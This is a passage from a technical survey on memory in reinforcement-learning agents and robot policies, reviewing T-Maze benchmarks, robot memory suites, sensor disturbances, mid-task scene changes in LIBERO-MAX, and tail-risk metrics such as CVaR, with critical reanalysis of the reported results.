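A task's credit-assignment length is the largest $c(h)$ that occurs under an optimal policy. If the task's only reward comes at the end, this equals the length of the episode. The two measures also distinguish between the delays in the previous section. According to Ni and colleagues, delaying observations, actions or rewards by $n$ steps gives a reward memory length of $n$, but only delayed actions and rewards may make credit assignment hard.

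They then built a T-Maze for each demand. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the sign, walks down the corridor and turns at the end. It loses a little reward at every step on which it is behind schedule, so moving forward helps immediately and the credit-assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. In the Active T-Maze, the sign stands one step behind the start. The agent has to step back to read it, and the detour brings no benefit until the agent picks the correct exit at the end, so both lengths equal the episode length. An agent without memory can average 0.5 in either maze by walking straight and guessing.

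The passive maze doesn't fully separate memory from late rewards. Credit-assignment length concerns the agent's moves, and storing the sign is not a move, but the network learns to store the sign only from a reward at the far end of the corridor. An agent can therefore fail the maze because its memory of the sign fades or because training never taught it to store the sign.

The agents learned with a variant of DQN, using either an LSTM or a transformer whose window covered the whole episode. Training ran for up to 10 million steps with ten random seeds. The transformer solved the passive maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, with average returns below 0.5. An agent that forgot only the sign would still have averaged 0.5, so some of these agents hadn't learned to walk straight to an exit.

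Moving the sign back by one step removed most of the transformer's advantage. It still did better than the LSTM at lengths of around 100 steps, but both failed the active maze at 250. Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment, because the transformer could remember a sign for that long and, judging by its returns, it reached the junction. Part of the difficulty is that an agent gains nothing from reading the sign until it learns to use it, and it gets little practice at that while it seldom reads the sign. Adding layers to the transformer helped at lengths of up to about 100 steps but not beyond.

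The record of 1,500 steps also depended on the maze being simple. In an image-based task where the agent had to match a colour shown at the start of the episode, neither network did much better than guessing, though the transformer collected more of the small rewards along the way. On most masked control tasks, which need only a few steps of memory, the transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM.

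These results are for small transformers from 2023. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a GRU and several kinds of transformer on a passive maze of 128 cells. All of them recalled the sign every time, so a passive maze of this length no longer distinguishes between well-trained memory models. This is consistent with the earlier LSTM result, since the maze is only about half as long as the one where the LSTM started to fail.

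### Replacing what is out of date

An agent can pass all of these mazes without discarding anything from memory. The Endless T-Maze in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) joins several corridors in a row. A sign at the start of each corridor shows which way to turn at its end, and all earlier signs become irrelevant. The agent gains 1 point for a correct turn, loses 1 for a wrong turn, and loses 0.01 for failing to move forward in a corridor. The corridors are either all the same length or have random lengths up to a maximum.

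The task requires the newest sign to prevail, though the agent doesn't strictly have to erase the others. A transformer can store every sign as long as it attends to the latest. A recurrent network has to fit the new sign into the same memory as the old one. In an LSTM, the update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t,$$

where $c$ is the memory, $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ control how much to keep and how much to add. Suppose one entry stores left as +1 and right as −1. If the forget gate $f_t$ stays at 1, a right after a left gives 0, and the agent knows neither. If the gate drops to 0 when a new sign appears, only the new sign remains.

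Shchendrigin and colleagues trained all agents with PPO. They tested a memoryless network, an LSTM, the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), which caches its internal states from earlier steps, and two models with more structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps traces of past inputs that decay exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores a matrix and learns which parts of it to strengthen or weaken. The table gives success rates for corridors of up to five steps, with the same conditions in training and testing. An episode counts as a success only if every turn is correct. The last column gives the success rate from guessing at each junction.

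| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 67% | 17% | 24% | 12.5% |
| 5, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 84% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 10, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 23% | 61% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1, random length | 100% | 92% | 55% | 47% | 26% | 50% |
| 3, random length | 100% | 43% | 4% | 15% | 1% | 12.5% |
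| 5, random length | 100% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| 10, random length | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

With corridors of up to ten steps, the LSTM succeeded at least 98% of the time when the lengths were random. When the lengths were fixed, its success rate fell to 69% with five corridors and 83% with ten. FFM solved up to five of these fixed-length corridors but failed completely with three or more random-length ones.

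Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the ranking to how each model forgets. The LSTM learns when to clear its memory. FFM forgets by a more rigid rule, which works when every sign is the same age at its junction. With random corridor lengths, a four-step-old sign may be current in one corridor and obsolete in another. The paper classes SHM as having no explicit forgetting mechanism and GTrXL as relying on its cache. A comparison of three recurrent networks supports the explanation. When the number or length of corridors changed after training, a plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in few cases, a GRU in more and the LSTM in most.

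The explanation fits the recurrent networks better than the other models. SHM learns to weaken selected parts of its memory, so it has a way to forget. GTrXL failed even with a single short corridor, where there is nothing to replace. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards destabilised its training, but the reward came within five steps, and the transformer of Ni and colleagues coped with waits of up to 1,500 steps. GTrXL also completed ten fixed corridors 61% of the time but five only 4%. A model that can't replace old signs would do worse with ten than with five, so these results look more like uneven training than a limit of the architecture.

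Some of the other numbers also warrant caution. The memoryless agent succeeded only 26% of the time in one corridor of random length, about half the rate expected from guessing, so random lengths made the task harder in ways unrelated to memory. Shchendrigin and colleagues state that each result averages ten runs, but they report a standard error of 0.31 for the LSTM's success rate of 0.69. Ten rates between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard error above about 0.15, and 0.31 would be possible only with three runs or fewer.

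Their other task, Color-Cubes, requires the agent to replace some memories while keeping others. On a five-by-five grid, the agent has to find the cube of a given colour three times, with a new colour each time. It sees the colours only at certain moments, and cubes other than the target sometimes jump to new positions. In the medium version, a jump reveals all positions and colours again. In the extreme version, it reveals only the positions, so the agent has to work out which cube moved.

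Every agent scored zero on both versions. The results table includes no agent that sees the colours throughout, so the zeros could reflect a failure to update memory or some other difficulty, such as finding enough reward to learn from. On a trivial version with one cube and one target, GTrXL, FFM and SHM succeeded every time, but the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time.

Wang, Xue and colleagues tested replacement more cleanly by changing only the rule for writing to memory. Their model, Recurrent Summary Memory, is a transformer that reads 32 steps at a time and carries a small summary from one block to the next. One version overwrites the summary after each block, and the other adds new content to it. In their MazeRunner task, the agent looks for three goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls. At the training length of 500 steps, the two versions did about equally well. The trained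 agents were then run for 4,000 steps. In the last 500, the overwriting version reached 26.6 goals and the adding version 5.0, even though the maze had stayed the same. When the maze changed every 1,000 steps, the overwriting version reached 23.0 goals per 500 steps on the fourth maze, and the adding version reached 0.4. The adding version's summaries had grown to tens of times the size of the overwriting version's.

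So overwriting mattered far more in long runs than within the training length. On the unchanged maze, a version that cleared its summary after every block still reached 19.2 goals, compared with 19.1 for the GRU, so the GRU's score isn't evidence that it remembered anything for longer than 32 steps. Key-to-Door, where the agent returns repeatedly to a hidden key and door in a dark room, is a better test of longer memory. In the last 500 steps, the agent without a carried summary opened 2.9 doors, the GRU 40.6 and the overwriting model 46.0.

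### Robot tasks sorted by what there is to remember

Robot benchmarks usually sort memory tasks by content instead of length. MIKASA-Robo, which Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025), in *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, introduced, has 32 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table, in four classes:

- Object memory concerns the properties of things the robot can no longer see, such as the colour of a cube.
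- Spatial memory concerns places and movements, such as where a cube stood before the robot moved it.
- Sequential memory requires the right order, as when the robot must touch coloured cubes in the order in which they appeared.
- Memory capacity concerns how many items the robot can hold at once.

Cherepanov and colleagues first checked that the tasks are solvable by training a memoryless PPO agent on the full simulator state, which includes the facts the robot would otherwise have to remember. The agent succeeded 100% of the time, which rules out broken tasks and impossible movements. This test doesn't isolate memory, because the agent also didn't have to interpret camera images. The benchmark allows a closer comparison, in which the agent gets the camera images together with the missing fact.

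In RememberColor, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps, waits five more and then has to pick out the same colour among three, five or nine cubes. In one of the main results, an LSTM agent with cameras and frequent rewards beat a memoryless one when there were three colours. With five or nine colours, both had success rates near zero. Cherepanov and colleagues take this as a sign of greater memory demand, but the wait is the same in every version, and nine colours take only about 1.6 bits more to store than three. An agent that touched a cube at random would succeed 20% of the time with five colours and 11% with nine, so rates near zero suggest that the agents rarely completed the movement. With rewards only for finished tasks, both agents failed even with three colours.

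*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides 16 robot tasks into four groups by the kind of memory they require. Temporal tasks involve counting, such as swinging a cube back and forth a set number of times. Spatial tasks require the robot to keep track of cubes under covers that may swap places. Object tasks require it to identify something it saw earlier, such as a cube that lit up briefly. Procedural tasks require it to watch a movement in a video and repeat it. The models learn by imitating 1,600 demonstrations, so they don't have to discover a strategy from reward.

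Dai and colleagues added 14 forms of memory to the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$. Some use a second model to write the next subgoal in words, based on the current image and earlier subgoals. Others store features of past camera frames or compress the past into a recurrent memory of fixed size. The table gives average success rates for each group, calculated from the results for individual tasks. For each form of memory, it shows the variant with the best overall average. MemER is an existing method that combines stored images with written subgoals.

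| Memory | Temporal | Spatial | Object | Procedural | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 17% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Recurrent | 36% | 23% | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| Written subgoals | 38% | 39% | 32% | 22% | 33% |
| MemER | 49% | 53% | 38% | 30% | 42% |
| Stored frames | 65% | 25% | 36% | 51% | 45% |
| Correct subgoals from the simulator | 84% | 93% | 95% | 64% | 84% |

The last row is an upper bound, since the robot is given the correct subgoals and no longer has to remember what to do next. Even then, it inserted a peg as demonstrated only 16% of the time, so that task mainly tests fine control. When it had to press a button at exactly the right moment, it succeeded 50% of the time with correct subgoals, not much more than the 42% with stored frames.

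Two spatial tasks give a likely example of information that was never stored. The model with written subgoals found the right cube 89% of the time when a video showed the cubes being covered before the robot began, but only 24% of the time when they were covered while the robot was pressing a button. The subgoal at that moment probably concerned the button and recorded nothing about the cubes. MemER, which keeps images, succeeded 72% of the time, and correct subgoals raised the rate to 95%.

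Written subgoals excelled in only two of the four counting tasks that Dai and colleagues tested, so their conclusion that subgoals excel at counting is too broad. Subgoals worked well for counting cubes but failed at counting swings, with at most 7% success when a trained model wrote them, compared with 92% for the best model with stored frames. The boundary between two swings is hard to find from a single image and a list of earlier instructions.

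Recurrent memory did worst, but its low scores are weak evidence against recurrence in general. Dai and colleagues suspect that adding a few recurrent layers to a finished model made training unstable. Their recurrent variants also trained on a quarter as many examples, because they used batches of 16 instead of 64 for the same number of steps.

### Same dynamics, different hidden facts

The tasks in MIKASA-Robo and RoboMME differ both in the movements they require and in what the robot must remember, so their scores reflect control as well as memory. The physics is much more uniform in Memory-T-Bench, from *Remember what you did?* (2026). In each task, the agent pushes T-shaped blocks across a flat surface, and the tasks differ mainly in what the current image leaves out. The benchmark also uses imitation learning, and compares a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of actions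 from the current observation, with the same kind of policy plus an LSTM memory. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

| Task | What the current image hides | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one block to a goal | Nothing the policy needs | 94% | 98% |
| Visit three goals, each once | Which goals are done | 56% | 94% |
| Swap two blocks | Where each block started | 74% | 94% |
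| Swap two blocks, starting places shuffled | Where each block started | 48% | 92% |
| Find the one track with low friction | Which tracks the agent has tried | 62% | 90% |

The memory made little difference when the image was sufficient and a large difference when it wasn't. Some of the drop without memory could come from the longer tasks, since a policy that reaches one goal 94% of the time would reach three in a row only about 83% of the time. Making finished goals change colour in the three-goal task would remove this ambiguity. The effect of extra training data also suggests that missing information contributed to the drop. As the number of demonstrations of the three-goal task increased from 80 to 320, success rose from 42% to 94% with memory but varied between 26% and 56% without it, with no clear trend.

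The LSTM was trained in three stages, unlike the recurrent networks in the reinforcement learning suites. It first learned to reconstruct the robot's past movements in simplified form. The policy then trained with this memory frozen, and finally both trained together. On the three-goal task, this schedule gave 94%, compared with 66% when everything trained together from the start and 46% when the memory was adjusted right after the first stage instead of being frozen. The best memory reconstructed the past less accurately after the final stage than before it, so accurate reconstruction was not what the policy needed most.

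Memory-Manip-Bench extends the comparison to seven tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as searching drawers for a soda can without reopening an empty one. The policy with memory averaged 64% success, compared with 41% for the diffusion policy without it. It improved most on swapping two blocks, where success rose from 18% to 86%. MemoryVLA, an existing model with memory, averaged 6%. *Remember what you did?* draws no conclusion about MemoryVLA's memory from this result, because the model lacked the wrist camera that the other policy used for precise grasping.

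### Why the rankings disagree

| Task | Learning | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze, Ni and colleagues | Reinforcement | Keep one cue | Transformer far ahead of LSTM from 250 steps |
| Active T-Maze, Ni and colleagues | Reinforcement | Keep a cue and wait for the reward | Transformer ahead at about 100 steps, both fail at 250 |
| Endless T-Maze, Shchendrigin and colleagues | Reinforcement | Replace a cue | LSTM first, GTrXL mostly near guessing |
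| Key-to-Door for 4,000 steps, Wang, Xue and colleagues | Reinforcement | Keep using what was found | Overwritten summary, then GRU, then full-history transformer |
| RoboMME, Dai and colleagues | Imitation | Mixed | Stored frames first, recurrent memory last |
| Memory-T-Bench, *Remember what you did?* | Imitation | Track progress and failures | LSTM far ahead of no memory |

The disagreement is partly due to differences in what the tasks demand. Attention can reach an old input directly, which suits tasks that require recalling a single cue from long ago. But in *Memory Gym*, Pleines and colleagues (2023) were surprised to find that a GRU beat a transformer by large margins on endless tasks. These tasks keep adding things to remember, like the game in which players recite an ever longer packing list.

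Wang, Xue and colleagues found that the ranking of two memory architectures can change even when the training method doesn't. Their GRU and full-history transformer did equally well on the passive maze and similarly on Key-to-Door at the training length. After 4,000 steps in the same room, the GRU opened 40.6 doors per 500 steps and the transformer 28.2. By then the transformer's stored history was eight times as long as in training, while the GRU's memory was the same size. When the room changed every 500 steps, both did poorly, with the GRU opening 1.6 doors and the transformer 0.8.

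Differences in task demands can't explain why one transformer recalled a sign after 1,500 steps and another, GTrXL, failed after five. The two agents differed in architecture and learning algorithm. Ni and colleagues trained the first repeatedly on stored experience. GTrXL was trained with PPO, which discards its data after a few updates, and this may hurt models that need a lot of data. But PPO can't be the whole reason, because a plain transformer also trained with PPO coped best with short sensor outages in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiments. GTrXL's result is therefore better evidence about its training setup than about transformers in general.

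The results for recurrent memory on robots differ just as much. In RoboMME, it summarised camera images for a large model that had been trained without memory. In Memory-T-Bench, it was an LSTM in a small policy trained for each task, and the first phase of training taught it to track the robot's own movements. Changing the training schedule alone changed the LSTM's success rate by 48 percentage points, more than twice the gap between stored frames and recurrent memory in RoboMME.

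With imitation, the robot also never has to learn from a late reward that a fact was worth storing, because the demonstration provides the correct action when that fact matters. Success in RoboMME or Memory-T-Bench is therefore no reason to expect the same memory to solve the Active T-Maze, where both the LSTM and the transformer failed at 250 steps.

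## Tests that change conditions after training

Designers can test how an agent handles faults it has never encountered by changing the conditions after training. They can alter the task, disturb the sensors and motors throughout an episode, or change the scene after the agent has started to act. If the scene changes, the agent may still be relying on information it stored or plans it made before the change.

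### New levels and unfamiliar noise

Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at such tests for memory in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*. They noted that research on generalisation in reinforcement learning had not specifically addressed memory, and proposed a set of memory tasks with separate training and held-out levels. They also built an agent for these tasks, the Memory Recall Agent, which combines a short-term store with a record of past episodes.

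Held-out levels can interpolate between the training settings or extrapolate beyond them. Suppose an agent trains on the cart with the lamp, with gaps of 100 and 300 steps between the signal and the bonus. A test with a gap of 200 steps interpolates, and one with 500 steps extrapolates. A GRU whose gate stays at 0.005 keeps 22% of the signal after 300 steps but 8% after 500, so it could pass the 200-step test and fail the 500-step test. Wang, Xue and colleagues also tested extrapolation, with 4,000-step runs after training on 500 steps.

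*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that keeps each task's goal the same but disturbs the interaction between agent and environment. Separate modules can alter the agent's observations, the rewards it sees, its actions, or the environment itself, for instance by changing gravity or the length of a robot's torso. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

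The formal model doesn't cover every fault that motivates it. Gu and colleagues name time delays as a cause of inaccurate observations, but they define the disturbed observation as $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$, a function of the current state alone. This definition covers noise and masking. The output of a delayed or stuck sensor depends on earlier states, so the module would need memory to simulate one. Disturbed rewards matter only during training unless the policy receives rewards as an input.

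Most of Gu and colleagues' experiments use in-training disturbance, their term for disturbance present in both training and testing. They also tested PPO on HalfCheetah with post-training disturbance, which appears only in testing. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, and they fell faster when the agent had trained without noise. Gu and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't tabulate the final returns, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

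Training under a disturbance didn't always prevent it from lowering an agent's performance. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on the Ant robot when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. But PCRPO, an algorithm that maximises reward under safety constraints, did better on Walker2d with disturbances than without them. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance in training may improve performance.

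In another experiment, a large language model received the current state and reward and chose false observations for a PPO agent on the Ant task. These lowered returns more than uniform random noise did, so a policy with a high average return under random errors may still do badly under the most harmful errors of similar size. None of these experiments compares memory models, so they don't show whether memory helps or hurts when the disturbance is new.

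### What one bad frame leaves behind

Wang and colleagues tested how a changed observation affects a trained agent's memory in POPGym Arcade, whose tasks show the agent a screen image at each step. After training agents and recording episodes, they added noise to a single frame of a recording, replayed the recording through the trained network, and compared the network's later outputs with the original ones. The later frames were the same in both runs, so any difference in later outputs must have come through the memory.

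The comparison uses relative action values,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a'),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Subtracting the average removes changes that affect all actions equally, since these don't alter the agent's choice. On cart-pole, one noisy frame could still change the relative values enough to alter the chosen action 50 steps later, and even 100 steps later.

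This agent's memory was an LRU, a state-space model in which an error in one input fades at a rate fixed in training, regardless of what the agent observes afterward. If an entry shrinks by 1% per step, 61% of the error remains after 50 steps and 37% after 100. Later layers can amplify what remains or filter it out, but the first memory layer cannot erase it early. Faster decay would remove the error sooner, but it would also remove useful signals such as the lamp sooner.

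A GRU could in principle keep its gates closed to a bad frame or overwrite it later, but it learns to do so only if bad frames occur in training. Wang and colleagues also found lasting effects in a GRU trained with PPO and in a linear transformer trained with DQN, so the problem isn't limited to one memory model or learning algorithm.

A noisy frame might do unusual damage because the layers that process images were not trained on such frames. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues instead shuffled the first few frames of a recording, so that each frame was familiar and only the order was wrong. The later values and actions still changed, both for LRU agents on two board games and for a transformer on cart-pole. An agent can therefore react badly to an unfamiliar history even if it stores an accurate record of every frame.

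Wang and colleagues write that a single unfamiliar observation can be disastrous for a policy, but the replay test doesn't measure how much return the agent would lose. When a pole is nearly upright, pushing left may be almost as good as pushing right, so a tiny change in value can reverse the choice with little loss of return. In a live episode, a different action would also lead to different observations, which might correct the error or make it worse. Restarting the simulator from the recorded state, once with the clean memory and once with the corrupted one, would measure the loss.

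If a policy read only a fixed window of raw frames, such as the last ten, the bad frame would directly affect it for at most ten steps. This remedy suits only tasks with weak partial observability, and Wang and colleagues report no test of how window length affects recovery.

### How much the agent relies on old frames

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to a habit that agents acquire in training. To measure it, they calculate how strongly the action values at the end of a recording, step $n$, would respond to a small change in each earlier frame. The share that belongs to frame $t$ is

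$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat{s}_n, a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat{s}_n, a) \rVert_1},$$

where $\hat{s}_n$ is the memory model's output at step $n$. If the sensitivity is 6 for the current frame and 1 for each of four earlier frames, the current frame has a share of 60%. The recall density is the average of these shares over many recordings, after rescaling each recording's length to run from 0 to 1.

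The clearest results come from the fully observable tasks, each of which has a partially observable version with the same dynamics. In the fully observable tasks, the current frame contains everything the agent needs, so all of the recall density should fall on it. But frames from the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial influence in every task, even though a direct connection from the current frame to the policy would have let the network bypass the memory. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "value smearing".

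Smearing may be harmless in familiar conditions. Past frames of a balanced pole are consistent with the current one, so an agent that uses both can reach the same decision as one that uses only the current frame. The LRU agents scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on every version of cart-pole. Their reliance on past frames becomes a weakness only when those frames contain something the agents didn't encounter in training.

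Recall density measures each frame's share of the total sensitivity, not the size of that total. It is based on tiny changes in the pixels, and an agent may respond quite differently to a heavily corrupted frame. Wang and colleagues say they have not proved that smearing causes the lower scores that memory models sometimes get on fully observable tasks. They tested only agents that learn without a model of the environment, and suggest that learning to predict the next state might reduce the problem.

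### Changing the scene in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the simulated world while a robot arm is carrying out an instruction. The benchmark has 8,000 cases, each with two runs. In the first, the policy attempts the task without interruption. In the second, the simulator replays the first run's actions until the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of a chosen object, then introduces one lasting change, and the policy continues from there. Because both runs have the same history up to that point, the difference in success measures the effect of the change.

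The tests cover eight kinds of change, with 1,000 cases each. The object or its destination may move, the camera may shift, or the image may become noisy and partly blocked. The lighting or colours may change, and irrelevant objects or an obstacle may appear. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 released policies without training them on these events. Eight are vision-language-action models, five are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop, and one combines the two. Many of the starting scenes already differ from the standard LIBERO tasks, so even the uninterrupted runs partly test generalisation.

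Every policy succeeded less often when a change occurred. The table shows eight of the policies, and its last four columns give the difference in success rate, in percentage points, for each of four kinds of change.

| Policy | No change | Change | Earlier successes lost | Object moves | Camera shifts | Noisy image | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 20.8% | −32.0 | −17.9 | −20.6 | +0.6 |
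| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.7% | 65.7% | 21.6% | −34.6 | −23.9 | −22.3 | +0.2 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | 26.6% | −43.7 | +0.9 | −27.5 | +0.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 69.3% | 50.0% | 33.7% | −52.5 | −31.8 | −17.3 | +0.3 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 39.4% | 42.3% | −34.7 | −31.5 | −67.9 | −7.6 |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | 43.3% | −52.3 | −55.9 | −30.0 | +0.7 |
| Fast-WAM | 42.0% | 24.0% | 49.8% | −30.4 | −28.1 | −43.1 | −3.6 |
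| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 56.1% | −23.9 | −14.7 | −18.5 | −2.3 |

SmolVLA shows why Zhang and colleagues report lost successes as well as average differences. Its overall success rate fell by only 11 points, the smallest drop among the 14 policies, but it had solved few cases to begin with. It failed in more than half of those cases once the scene changed.

However, the share of lost successes can overstate the harm. When the camera shifted, HiMem-WAM failed in 66 of the 725 cases it had solved before but succeeded in 67 it had failed, so its overall success rate barely changed. Some cases are so close to the boundary between success and failure that almost any disturbance might change the result. Repeating the uninterrupted runs with a different random seed would show how many successes a policy loses without any change in the scene.

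The averages also include cases in which the gripper never got close enough to trigger the event, so nothing changed. These made up to about 12% of cases, depending on the policy. The loss when the event did occur is therefore somewhat larger than the table shows.

### An unfamiliar view or an unexpected change

A policy can fail after a camera shift because it can't handle the new view or because the view changes halfway through the run. To tell these causes apart, Zhang and colleagues also ran all 1,000 camera cases with the camera shifted from the start.

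| Policy | Original view | Shifted from the start | Shifted during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the shift came later. Most of the loss for X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ therefore comes from the unfamiliar view, and starting with the familiar view helps. In 74 of the 106 cases that X-VLA solved with the original view and with a late shift but failed with an early one, the gripper never came within 18 centimetres of the object. With the camera shifted by a quarter of the full amount, X-VLA's success rate rose to 36.0% for an early shift and 51.7% for a late one.

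Some failures appear to depend on the view changing during the task. Across the three policies, a policy solved 1,127 cases both with the original view and with the shifted view from the start. In 84 of these, about 7%, the same policy failed when the view changed partway through. Since some cases flip between success and failure for minor reasons, this is weak evidence that the change caused the failures.

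HiMem-WAM has a memory for the stages of a task, and the camera shift hardly affected it. Its memory may not be the reason, because it also did well when the camera was shifted from the start and there was no earlier view to remember. It did poorly when objects moved. The policies being compared also differ in size, training data and design, so the results can't isolate the effect of memory.

### Looking more often doesn't close the gap

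These policies predict blocks of actions, so a robot may keep following a plan made before the change. Zhang and colleagues use the term "stale-action exposure" for the number of old actions the robot executes before it next observes the scene. For the six policies with detailed records, average exposure ranged from 2.0 to 7.5 actions.

The averages are close to what we would expect if changes arrived at random points within a block. A policy that takes a new observation after every $Q$ actions would then have an average of $(Q-1)/2$ old actions left. This gives 2 for $\pi_{0.5}$, which takes one every 5 actions, and the measured average is 2.02. For Cosmos-Policy, which takes one every 16, it gives 7.5, and the measured average is 7.47. Stale-action exposure therefore depends mainly on how the robot runs the policy, and it doesn't show whether the policy detected the change at the next observation.

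Zhang and colleagues then varied $Q$ on a fixed subset of 800 cases. Each table entry gives the success rate without a change, then with one.

| Actions between looks | X-VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.9% / 10.8% | 74.1% / 61.1% | 61.2% / 41.9% | 38.2% / 18.2% |
| 4 | 40.0% / 19.0% | 77.2% / 64.1% | 66.2% / 48.2% | 47.4% / 25.0% |
| 8 | 52.4% / 29.5% | 80.0% / 67.2% | 69.2% / 51.4% | 47.6% / 28.0% |
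| 12 | 57.6% / 34.6% | not possible | 65.5% / 53.2% | 46.8% / 26.4% |
| 16 | 60.4% / 39.2% | not possible | 66.1% / 50.8% | 43.9% / 25.9% |

All four policies did worst when they received a new observation every two actions, even when the scene never changed. This may be because each new block of actions starts a slightly different movement before the robot has finished the previous one. For X-VLA and GR00T, the number of actions the policy predicted also changed with $Q$, so the results don't isolate the effect of more frequent observations.

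Wen and colleagues found that fresher images can help when a target keeps moving. In LIBERO-MAX, the scene changes only once, so an image a few actions old is misleading only briefly. After that, success depends on whether the policy can finish the task in the changed scene. At every setting, the success rate was at least 11 points lower with a change than without one, and policies with more stale actions didn't consistently have larger drops.

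The size of the gap can also be a poor guide to which setting is best. X-VLA's gap was 11 points when it took a new observation every two actions and 21 points when it took one every 16, but its success rate after a change was nearly four times as high at the 16-action setting.

### Recovering part of a corrupted image

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair corrupted images before they reached the policy. They tested this with X-VLA on 300 cases in which noise appeared during the task and black patches covered 8% or 16% of the image. Their filter fills the patches from the surrounding pixels and smooths the noise. One version uses a simple test of image quality to determine whether to apply the filter.

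With this version, success after the corruption rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, which recovered about a quarter of the drop the corruption had caused. Success without the corruption stayed at about 67%. The filter fixed 33 failures and caused 12 new ones. Applying it to every image worked about as well, with 47.3% success after the corruption.

The filter works without a signal that a fault has occurred, but its designers knew what kind of fault to expect. The quality test checks for noise and nearly black rectangles, so it might miss a frozen image or a tinted lens. The filter also treats each image separately. The robot had seen the scene clearly before the corruption began, so a policy that remembered what was behind a patch might recover more, but the experiment doesn't test this.

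### What an average hides

Average return can hide rare failures. Suppose one cart-pole policy earns a return of 490 in every episode. Another earns 500 in 98% of episodes and drops the pole almost at once in the other 2%, for a return near 0. Both average about 490, but only the second fails completely in some episodes. If a bad frame makes a policy fail in one episode out of 1,000, its average return falls by about half a point out of 500, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

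Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. It is 490 for the first policy. For the second, two fifths of the worst 5% of episodes return 0 and the rest return 500, so CVaR is 300. The worst-case return, a stricter measure, would be 490 for the first policy and 0 for the second. Gu and colleagues mention both measures as alternatives, but mostly report ordinary performance in the disturbed environment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also scored their agents by mean return.

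The robustness margins of Kraske and colleagues account for the most harmful sensor error within a limit, but they bound the expected return under that error, so a policy could stay within the margin and still fail badly in a few episodes. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues come closer to describing single episodes by bounding the loss in an individual run and showing how returns are distributed.

LIBERO-MAX reveals failures concentrated in one kind of change. Fast-WAM lost 18 points overall, near the middle of the 14 policies, but its success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3% with noisy images. Each kind of change has two fixed settings, so the result for one kind can also hide large differences. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the success rate after a camera shift differed by 35.6 points between the two settings, though they also used different starting scenes.

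The fewer episodes a test has, the more likely it is to miss a rare failure. If a policy succeeds in all of $n$ independent episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. That is about 3% for a hundred episodes and 0.3% for a thousand. These figures apply only to conditions like those in the test.

Success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. In LIBERO-MAX, an arm that stops short of a bowl and one that hits an obstacle and fails each count as one failure, while an arm that hits the obstacle but still completes the task counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues did not measure contacts or other safety outcomes, and they caution that completing a task does not show that a policy is safe to deploy. They also have not finished having people check that every changed task is still feasible, so some failures may be unavoidable.

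## Evidence from physical robots and field systems

On a physical robot, hidden state, delay and sensor faults occur together, and designers can't switch them off one at a time. Many therefore use domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many simulated versions of the robot, each with different physics, noise and delays. They hope the real robot will behave like another of these versions.

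### A robot hand trained only in simulation

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) describes a policy that makes a five-fingered robot hand turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. A new target appears after each success. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 successes. The policy is an LSTM trained with PPO and chooses an action about 12 times per second.

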